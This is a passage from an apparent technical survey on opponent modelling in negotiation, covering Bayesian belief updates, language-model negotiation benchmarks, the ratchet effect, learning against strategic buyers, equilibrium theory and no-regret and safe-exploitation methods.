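A designer can also keep an explicit belief about the opponent and use the language model only to interpret messages. Konishi and colleagues do this in their extension of Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. The language model reduces a message to a target and a stance for or against it. The target can be an issue, an option or a comparison between two of either. Each hypothesis *h* about the sender's preferences then gets a new probability:

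P(h | offer, statement) ∝ P(offer | h) · P(statement | h) · P(h).

Multiplying the two likelihoods treats the offer and the statement as independent evidence. When a party proposes union jobs and adds that union jobs are important, both express the same decision, so the belief will move too far.

A statement can also change the odds between two hypotheses more than an offer can. With five issues, Hindriks and Tykhonov's ranking gives weights from 1/15 to 5/15, so a statement that an issue is important can change the odds by a factor of up to 5. Konishi and colleagues set σ, the allowance for deviations from the concession schedule, to 1, so if utilities run from 0 to 1, one offer can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.65.

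In the test, six parties negotiated about a sports park, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The agreement rates below are for 500 runs in which all parties used the same method, and the errors are for the lead party's estimates.

| Method | Average squared error | All six agree | At least five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, no estimates | – | 37% | 76% |
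| Language model guesses the preferences | 163 | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian, offers only | 189 | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian, offers and statements | 159 | 62% | 89% |

The language model's direct guesses were almost as accurate as the combined method's, but full agreement was only about half as common with them. Errors were measured only for the lead party, so the other parties' guesses may have been worse. When only the lead party made estimates, adding statements raised full agreement from 45% to 46%, which is within the variation between runs. The lower error therefore made little difference to agreement by itself.

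*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* also uses a language model to interpret messages, then trains a smaller model to reproduce the resulting belief. It scores that belief after every turn with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, so a designer can see at which turn the agent went wrong.

### Newer models in repeated deals

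More recent models also have trouble learning from earlier deals. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, ran online shops for a simulated year, five times each. The models bought stock by writing to suppliers. A fixed program made each supplier's decisions, and a language model put them into words.

An honest supplier's lowest price for an item never changed. One supplier, for example, asked for 149.81 yuan but would have gone down to 101.27. A buyer who had once paid 110 would know that the supplier's lowest price was no higher than that, and could start the next negotiation at 110.

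Fan and colleagues measured how much more each model paid in 8,647 repeat purchases than the lowest price it had previously paid the same supplier for the same item. They calculated a score by dividing the result by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. A buyer who pays 120, then 110, then 105 scores below 1, while paying those prices in reverse order gives a score above 1.

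Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92) scored below 1, and only the Qwen model was better than random order by more than two standard deviations. Fifteen models were worse than random order by more than two standard deviations, which means their prices tended to rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.22 and Fable 5 scored 1.57. Alibaba's Qwen team built both the benchmark and the model that did best on this measure, so an independent replication would be useful.

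Forgetting may explain part of this. The software deleted the oldest messages once a model's record passed 120,000 tokens, and the models used only 2.1% of their actions on the notes that would have preserved old prices. Fan and colleagues could not separate forgetting from a failure to reason about the prices. Remembering the prices is not always enough, however. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve even though the prompt listed every earlier price and reward.

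### From a correct inference to a better offer

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledge of the opponent improves an agent's deals. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated over a car, with ten terms to settle. In some negotiations, one side's prompt ranked the other side's preferences and explained how to use them as leverage. The informed agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the preferences.

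Informing only the seller raised the buyer's average utility from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller mostly used the information to give the buyer what it wanted, without asking for enough in return. The small standard errors imply that these averages leave out failed negotiations, which rose from 13% to 22% of the total. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average stays at about 0.56 and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

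The prompts also told the agents that making a deal was important, which may have encouraged them to concede. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern, though the informed seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and did not bring the deals closer to Pareto optimality.

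In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. They had 13 models bargain over a price with a programmed opponent and state in each round what they believed about the opponent's reservation price, urgency and stance. None of the leading models' beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but came ninth in earnings, with 60% of the available gains. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, with 69%.

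Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule would produce. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its earnings and those of a near-optimal planner. Giving it the opponent's true type closed the gap completely, so Opus 4.7 can make good offers when it knows that type. The test does not show whether the exact probabilities helped so little because the model could not plan with them or because they still left the opponent's type too uncertain.

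All 13 models earned less, by 0.9% to 6.3% of the available gains, when the opponent's messages reflected its real stance than when they revealed little about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically.

Models are also slow to use what they can infer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The prompts included the probabilities and the profit formulas. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for fully rational players. This used up 21–34% of the possible gains, depending on how costly delay was.

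Liang and Xu also found that models from different companies bargain differently. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. An agent that knows which model it is facing could use such figures as a starting guess about an opponent it has never met. Because of these differences, Alibaba's Qwen may still bargain like Qwen when imitating an OpenAI model if it has few past conversations to copy.

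An agent that compares simulated outcomes does not have to work out an offer from a belief about its counterpart. Liu and colleagues' simulating agent did better than one that predicted its counterpart's budget or cost and put the prediction in its own prompt. Reinforcement learning also selects for results rather than accurate beliefs. The small buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* learned from its rewards alone and earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4. It moved from naive haggling to persuasion during training, and it kept its advantage against sellers with hostile personas.

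## When the opponent is learning or pretending

The methods so far all treat the opponent's reactions as a fixed rule that the agent can learn. This fails if the opponent knows that its replies will affect the agent's later offers, because it can then choose replies that lead the agent to believe what the opponent wants.

### A refusal that pays

The buyer with ten purchases to make assumed that the seller would accept any profitable offer. A seller whose cost is 35 gains 5N if it accepts the trial offer of 40 in each of N rounds. If it refuses once, the buyer concludes that the seller's cost is 55 and pays 60 from then on, so the seller gains 25(N − 1).

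| Rounds | Seller's gain from accepting 40 throughout | Seller's gain from refusing once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 225 |

Refusing is better when there are at least two rounds (N ≥ 2). If the seller discounts later rounds by a factor δ, the discounted number of rounds, D = 1 + δ + δ² + …, replaces N, and refusing is better when D is above 1.25. In an endless series, D is above 1.25 for any δ above 0.2, so only a very impatient seller would reply honestly.

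Both kinds of seller now refuse 40, so the trial gives the buyer no information about the seller's costs. Over ten rounds, a naive buyer gains 360, compared with the 432 it expected and the 400 it could have gained by offering 60 throughout. It also becomes certain that every seller has high costs. The error comes from its assumption that a low-cost seller would accept 40, not from Bayes' rule. A refusal has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so a buyer with the right likelihoods would have kept its belief at 0.3.

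Paying the seller to reveal its cost doesn't work either, because a high-cost seller would also accept any first offer high enough to persuade a low-cost one. With three rounds left, a low-cost seller gains 50 by pretending its cost is high. If it instead accepts a first offer of *x* and then sells twice at 40, it gains *x* − 35 + 10, so *x* would have to be at least 75. A high-cost seller would gain 20 by accepting 75 and refusing the later offers of 40, but only 10 by turning down the 75 and selling twice at 60.

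### The ratchet effect

A party that reveals it can do better faces tougher terms from then on, so it hides the fact. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled a regulator who can revise a firm's incentives after the first period, and showed that no first-period scheme makes every type of firm reveal itself.

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses repeated trade between a seller and a buyer whose valuation is private. The seller sets the prices, which reverses the roles in the two-seller example. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) describes the result for a known, finite number of rounds in which the seller can't commit to future prices. In every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the price in all but a constant number of final rounds is the lowest that any buyer might be willing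 to pay. In such an equilibrium, each party's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, which follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The two-seller example shows why the testing moves to the end. Suppose the buyer believes with probability 0.8 that the seller's cost is 35, and can offer only 40 or 60. In the last round, the seller accepts any profitable offer because refusing can't raise later offers. Offering 40 is then worth 48 to the buyer, and offering 60 is worth 40. In the first of ten rounds, however, a low-cost seller will refuse 40. Accepting would gain it 50 in total, while refusing gains it 25 in each of the next eight rounds and 5 in the last, for a total of 205. The buyer's best plan is to offer 60 nine times and then 40, which is worth 408. The buyer should therefore wait until the last round to test a seller that plans ahead, because the seller then gains nothing by pretending.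 It should offer 40 immediately if the seller accepts any profitable offer.

A buyer that could commit to offering 40 in every round would do even better. A low-cost seller would accept because refusing could not raise the price, and the buyer would gain 480 on average. Without this commitment, the buyer earns less because it is free to use what it learns.

Devanur and colleagues measured how much commitment is worth to a seller that sets prices. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller that commits to a price of 0.5 sells half the time, for an average revenue of n/4 over *n* rounds. Without commitment, total revenue stays below a constant, no matter how large *n* is. If the seller can promise only that it won't raise the price after a purchase, its revenue is

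√( n/2 + (log n)/8 + O(1) ),

where O(1) is a term that stays bounded. For 100 rounds this gives about 7, compared with 25 under full commitment. For 10,000 rounds it gives about 71, compared with 2,500. The promise helps because a buyer that accepts a price no longer has to fear a higher one.

Anonymity can also remove the reason to pretend. According to *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Liang's lecture notes on Hart and Tirole's paper, a seller that rents out a good and can recognise its customers earns less without commitment than with it. If the customers are anonymous, it earns the same with or without commitment. Similarly, if the agent used each seller's reply only to set its offers to other sellers, a low-cost seller would gain nothing by refusing 40. But the agent could then no longer adapt to individual sellers.

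### Learning prices from a buyer that plans ahead

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) examines when a seller can learn despite such pretence. In each of T rounds, the seller posts a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller announces its learning algorithm in advance, and the buyer chooses its best response to it.

Suppose the buyer values each item at 0.8 but accepts only prices below 0.05. Because higher prices earn nothing, an ordinary learning algorithm settles on a price below 0.05, and the buyer profits sooner if the algorithm learns faster. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the difference between what the seller earns and what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

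The results depend on the buyer's discounted horizon, T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T, where γₜ is the weight the buyer gives to round *t*. This is the same quantity as D in the two-seller example. For every seller algorithm, there is some buyer against which strategic regret is at least

T_γ / 12.

If the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ equals T, so the seller loses a fixed share of its revenue however long it learns. The seller could still get honest replies by posting random prices, because the replies would then not affect later prices. It would learn the buyer's values accurately but could not use them to set later prices without giving the buyer a reason to lie.

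If the buyer is less patient than the seller, learning becomes possible. For a buyer whose value *v* never changes, Amin and colleagues give a simple method. The seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal, and keeps it the same after each acceptance. Because each refusal lowers the price only slightly, an impatient buyer soon prefers to buy. With geometric discounting, strategic regret is at most

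√T · (4v·T_γ + 2v·ln(1/v)) + v.

This is a small share of revenue only if T_γ is much smaller than √T. For example, an honest buyer with a value of 0.8 would pay 8,000 in total over 10,000 rounds. The price falls by about 1% per refusal. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9, its horizon is 10 rounds, and it starts buying by the time the price has fallen to about 0.73. A sharper form of the bound limits the seller's loss to about 820, or 10%. If the discount factor is 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 rounds. The buyer is then guaranteed to start buying only by the time the price has fallen to 0.07, and the loss could reach 91%.

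When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can test each of a fixed set of prices for a block of rounds and then use the best one for the rest of the phase. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. The tests have to be long enough to give accurate estimates and to deter lying, since a buyer that refuses good prices during a test loses those purchases. This method requires geometric discounting and values drawn from a fixed distribution without sharp jumps. Ignoring logarithms, its regret grows no faster than T^α + T_γ^(1/α), where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1.

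Amin and colleagues consider the difference in patience realistic for online advertising, where an advertisement shown after a product launch may be worthless. In bargaining, an agent has no general reason to expect its opponent to be the less patient party. Amin and colleagues also cite Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), who found evidence of strategic bidding that lowered the seller's revenue in auctions for search advertisements. *Learning in repeated auctions*, a survey by Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), describes further ways for bidders to manipulate a seller that learns.

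### Solving for both parties at once

Equilibrium theory is an alternative to modelling the opponent as a fixed rule. It looks for a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so it already allows for pretence.

Take two parties who alternate offers over a sum of 1, with known discount factors δₐ for the agent and δₒ for the opponent. In equilibrium, each proposer offers the other exactly what waiting for its own turn would be worth. If *x* is the agent's share when it proposes and *y* the opponent's share when the opponent proposes, then 1 − x = δₒy and 1 − y = δₐx, which gives

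x = (1 − δₒ) / (1 − δₐδₒ).

The agent gets 0.53 if both discount factors are 0.9, but 0.91 if the opponent's falls to 0.5. An impatient opponent therefore has good reason to act patient, for example by refusing an early offer.

Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, analysed bargaining in which one party doesn't know which of two types its opponent is. He identified a class of equilibria that typically contains only one equilibrium, which depends on that party's initial belief about its opponent's type.

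Such a solution assumes a common prior: both parties start with the same probabilities for the types and know that they do. It also assumes that both are rational and expect the other to be. Suppose the buyer in the two-seller example has two rounds left and thinks the seller's cost is 35 with probability *p* = 0.95. In equilibrium, the buyer opens with 40, and a low-cost seller refuses with probability 2(1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 0.11. This makes the buyer indifferent between offering 40 and 60 after a refusal. The seller needs to know the buyer's *p* to calculate this probability. If it wrongly thought *p* was 0.8, it would refuse half the time.

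Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which the seller's value *s* and the buyer's value *b* are private, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In the most efficient equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45, which is 50% above its value, while one with a value of 0.6 asks for 0.65, only 8% above. A buyer that assumed a fixed markup of 17%, as in Bazaar, would overestimate the first seller's value and underestimate the second's.

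These parties trade only if the gain is more than 1/4, so they realise 84% of the possible gains on average. With probability 7/32, their prices show that a smaller gain exists, yet the rules require them to walk away. Ausubel and colleagues point out that walking away takes commitment. If the parties could continue bargaining, they would choose different opening prices, because those prices would affect what came next.

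Designers who model their opponents reply that real opponents often meet neither condition. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning and fairness affected the outcome, as well as rationality, and that players tended to refuse unequal offers. Liang and Xu found that language models also depart from equilibrium, taking longer to agree than rational players would. Yildiz shows that two parties can delay agreement if both are too optimistic about how often they will get to make offers, although they agree at once if their optimism will last long enough.

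Even fully rational parties may have many equilibria to choose from. Devanur and colleagues note that in their game without a fixed end, where the seller promises not to raise prices, the seller's equilibrium revenue can be anything between zero and what it would earn with full commitment. An agent that computes one equilibrium may therefore meet a rational opponent that is playing another.

The modellers' reply is a strong argument against always playing an equilibrium, but a weaker defence of treating the opponent as fixed, because pretending takes little sophistication. A low-cost seller only needs to notice that buyers raise their offers after a refusal to see the benefit of pretending its costs are high.

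### When both parties learn

Two parties that model each other may still reach an equilibrium in time, without computing one in advance. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs, holds a belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response. They proved that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict the future course of play accurately, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

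Beliefs meet this condition if they contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability. That strategy is the other player's complete rule for the whole game, including how it will react as it learns. The theorem covers only what happens along the path of play. Two players that each demand 5 crowns forever may predict each other perfectly but never learn whether either would have backed down if the other had demanded 7.

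*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows why a grain of truth is often hard to provide. Suppose each player in the demand game believes that the other is either yielding or firm, as in the earlier example. Both types draw their demands from fixed probabilities and ignore past play. The best response is to watch the other player and choose between 5 and 6 accordingly. That rule depends on past play, so it matches neither type. If both players follow it, neither player's actual strategy is among those the other considers possible.

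Adding the watching rule to both lists doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the longer list is more complicated again. Nachbar proves that this is general. He considers sets of strategies that are neutral, which roughly means that they treat both players and all actions alike and don't depend on the payoffs. All strategies that remember the last three rounds form such a set, as do all strategies that a finite program can carry out. The theorem applies to games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as its other actions. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs can do both of the following for both players:

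- let each player learn to predict any strategy in the set;
- give each player a best response that is also in the set.

For some games, including the coordination game Battle of the Sexes, this holds no matter how patient the players are. The theorem shows only that open-minded beliefs don't guarantee successful prediction.

One of Nachbar's examples uses matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a coin. Suppose both start with heads. The player that wants a match continues with heads, while the other switches to tails and wins every round from then on. The losing player has seen both heads and tails, so it concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. Heads and tails then look equally good to it, so it has no reason to stop playing heads.

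Counting can fail in the same way in bargaining. Suppose two players divide 10 crowns, can demand only 4 or 6, and each expects the other to repeat its past frequencies. Both start with one count for each demand and choose 4 when the two look equally good. Both then repeat the sequence 4, 4, 6 forever. Each correctly believes that the other demands 4 about two-thirds of the time, but neither notices that their demands always match. Each earns an average of 2.67 crowns per round, while a player that always demanded 4 would earn 4.

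Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, extend the problem to every learning rule, Bayesian or not. In some games, rational players who don't know each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. In a version of matching pennies with unknown payoffs, a player who confidently predicts heads chooses a definite reply. If the other player predicts that reply, it changes its move, and the original prediction fails. Randomising would avoid this, but a rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value, which has probability zero when payoffs vary continuously.

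This argument depends on games like matching pennies, which have no stable pair of definite actions. In the demand game, any two demands that add up to 10 are stable, so learners can settle on one of these pairs. This fits the simulations in which two learning agents reached agreement in most rounds.

### Forgetting old data and testing for change

An agent can at least prepare for an opponent whose behaviour changes. For example, it can reduce all its counts by a fixed factor before adding each new observation, so that old data gradually lose influence.

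Suppose an opponent in the demand game demands 4 for 48 rounds and then 5 for the last 12, regardless of what the agent does. The agent should demand 6 as long as it estimates the probability of a 4 to be above 5/6. If it starts without prior counts and weights all rounds equally, ten rounds end without a deal before it lowers its demand to 5. If it multiplies its old counts by 0.9 each round, only two rounds end without a deal.

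Forgetting makes the agent overreact to chance variation in the demands of an opponent that doesn't change. If the opponent has a fixed 0.9 probability of demanding 4, the agent should keep demanding 6. But a single demand of 5 reduces the agent's correct estimate of that probability from 0.90 to 0.81, and the agent lowers its own demand to 5.

Forgetting also makes pretence cheaper. An opponent that has been accepting 4 crowns can start demanding 5 to force the agent down. Against the agent that forgets, this costs the opponent two failed rounds, or 8 crowns, after which it earns an extra crown per round. The same tactic costs 40 crowns against the agent that remembers everything. Slow learning makes an agent harder to manipulate, but it also makes the agent adapt badly to a real change.

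Another method is to keep all the data until a test shows that the model no longer fits. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players frequently test their hypotheses about their opponents against recent actions and adopt a new hypothesis when the old one fails. For the opponent that demands 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, the agent could drop its model whenever the last ten rounds contain at least four 5s. If the opponent has not changed, this happens in 1.3% of ten-round periods. If the chance of a 5 rises to one half, it happens in 83% of ten-round periods after the change.

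If the opponent switches among a few known strategies, the agent can also model the switching, as Narayanan and Jennings do. But none of these methods can detect an opponent that pretends from the beginning, because a low-cost seller that refuses 40 in every round produces the same data as a high-cost seller.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

An agent can also do without a model of the opponent. A no-regret algorithm compares the agent's earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight:

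regret = maxₐ [ u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, b_T) ] − [ u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(a_T, b_T) ],

where aₜ and bₜ are the two parties' actions in round *t*. The algorithm guarantees that regret per round falls towards zero, whatever the opponent does. In the long run, it would therefore rule out the pattern of 4, 4 and 6, since always demanding 4 would have earned more.

The guarantee is weak in short games. Exponential weights, a standard method, gives a higher probability to demands that would have earned more so far. Over T rounds with K actions, its expected regret is at most √(T · ln K / 2) times the range of payoffs. For 60 rounds of the demand game, with nine demands and payoffs from 0 to 9, this bound is about 73 crowns, or 1.2 per round.

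A more basic problem is that the regret formula keeps the opponent's actions fixed when it changes the agent's. A buyer that offers 60 every time to a seller that would refuse 40 has no regret, because with those refusals held fixed, offering 40 would have earned nothing. Yet a seller whose cost is 35 would have accepted 40 if the buyer had been able to commit to it from the start.

A stricter measure, policy regret, accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy. Amin and colleagues explain that this is still not enough. A buyer can decide before play begins to accept only prices below 0.05, and keep to that rule whatever the seller does. A low price really is best against such a buyer, so the seller has little policy regret. But the buyer has still manipulated the seller, because it chose its rule in response to the seller's algorithm.

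Designers therefore need more than low regret. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies bidders who learn while an auctioneer tries to exploit them. Its goal is algorithms that combine low regret with strategic robustness, which concerns how much revenue the auctioneer can extract from the bidders.

### Risking only what has been won

Safe exploitation lets an agent use an opponent model while limiting how much it can lose if the model is wrong or manipulated. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent tries to exploit its opponent's mistakes but must still expect to earn at least the value of the game, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied how to do this in repeated games.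 According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), their strategies balance exploitation against an explicit safety allowance.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can also forfeit a round. If the agent plays each move with probability 1/3, it expects to earn at least zero. If the opponent forfeits once, the agent wins a point that did not depend on luck. If the agent's model then predicts that the opponent will play rock, the agent can risk that point by playing paper for certain in one round. At worst, the opponent plays scissors and the agent is back at zero. In general, an agent that has secured *k* points in this way chooses its best response to the model from among the strategies that can lose at most *k* in expectation.

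Lucky wins don't count towards *k*. If the agent plays at random and happens to beat the opponent's rock, it could just as easily have lost, so its allowance stays the same. The method requires the agent to know an equilibrium strategy. In large games such as no-limit poker, agents can compute only an approximate one, so Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the approximate strategy's worst-case payoff.

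The guarantee offers little protection in bargaining. In the demand game, the agent can secure only 1 crown per round, by demanding 1, because the opponent may always demand 9. After one round of 5 and 5, it is 4 crowns above that level. It could then make four failed demands of 7 without breaking the guarantee, since each would reduce this surplus by only 1 crown. But each failure would also cost it the 5 crowns it was earning from an equal split, and might provoke the opponent into refusing equal splits from then on. In a single sale, the agent can secure only its reservation value, so the rule permits any offer that is no worse for it than walking away.

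The worst case is also less plausible in bargaining. In a zero-sum game, an opponent serves its own interests by doing the agent as much harm as possible, but a seller that refuses every offer hurts the buyer and earns nothing itself. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a version for games that aren't zero-sum, in which the agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response.

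Applied to the two sellers, this means that with probability ε the seller accepts any profitable offer, and otherwise it plans ahead and refuses 40 if its cost is 35. If *p* is again the probability of a low cost, the buyer's opening offer of 40 succeeds with probability pε instead of *p*. For values of *p* up to 2/3, the trial then pays if

pε > 2/(N + 2).

With ten rounds and *p* = 0.3, the trial is worth making only if ε is above 0.56, so the buyer must think the seller is more likely than not to be naive. The buyer can estimate the product of *p* and ε without estimating each separately, because the product is the share of sellers who accept an opening offer of 40. If more than one in six similar sellers have accepted such an offer, the trial is worth making, at least until sellers learn how this buyer responds to a refusal.
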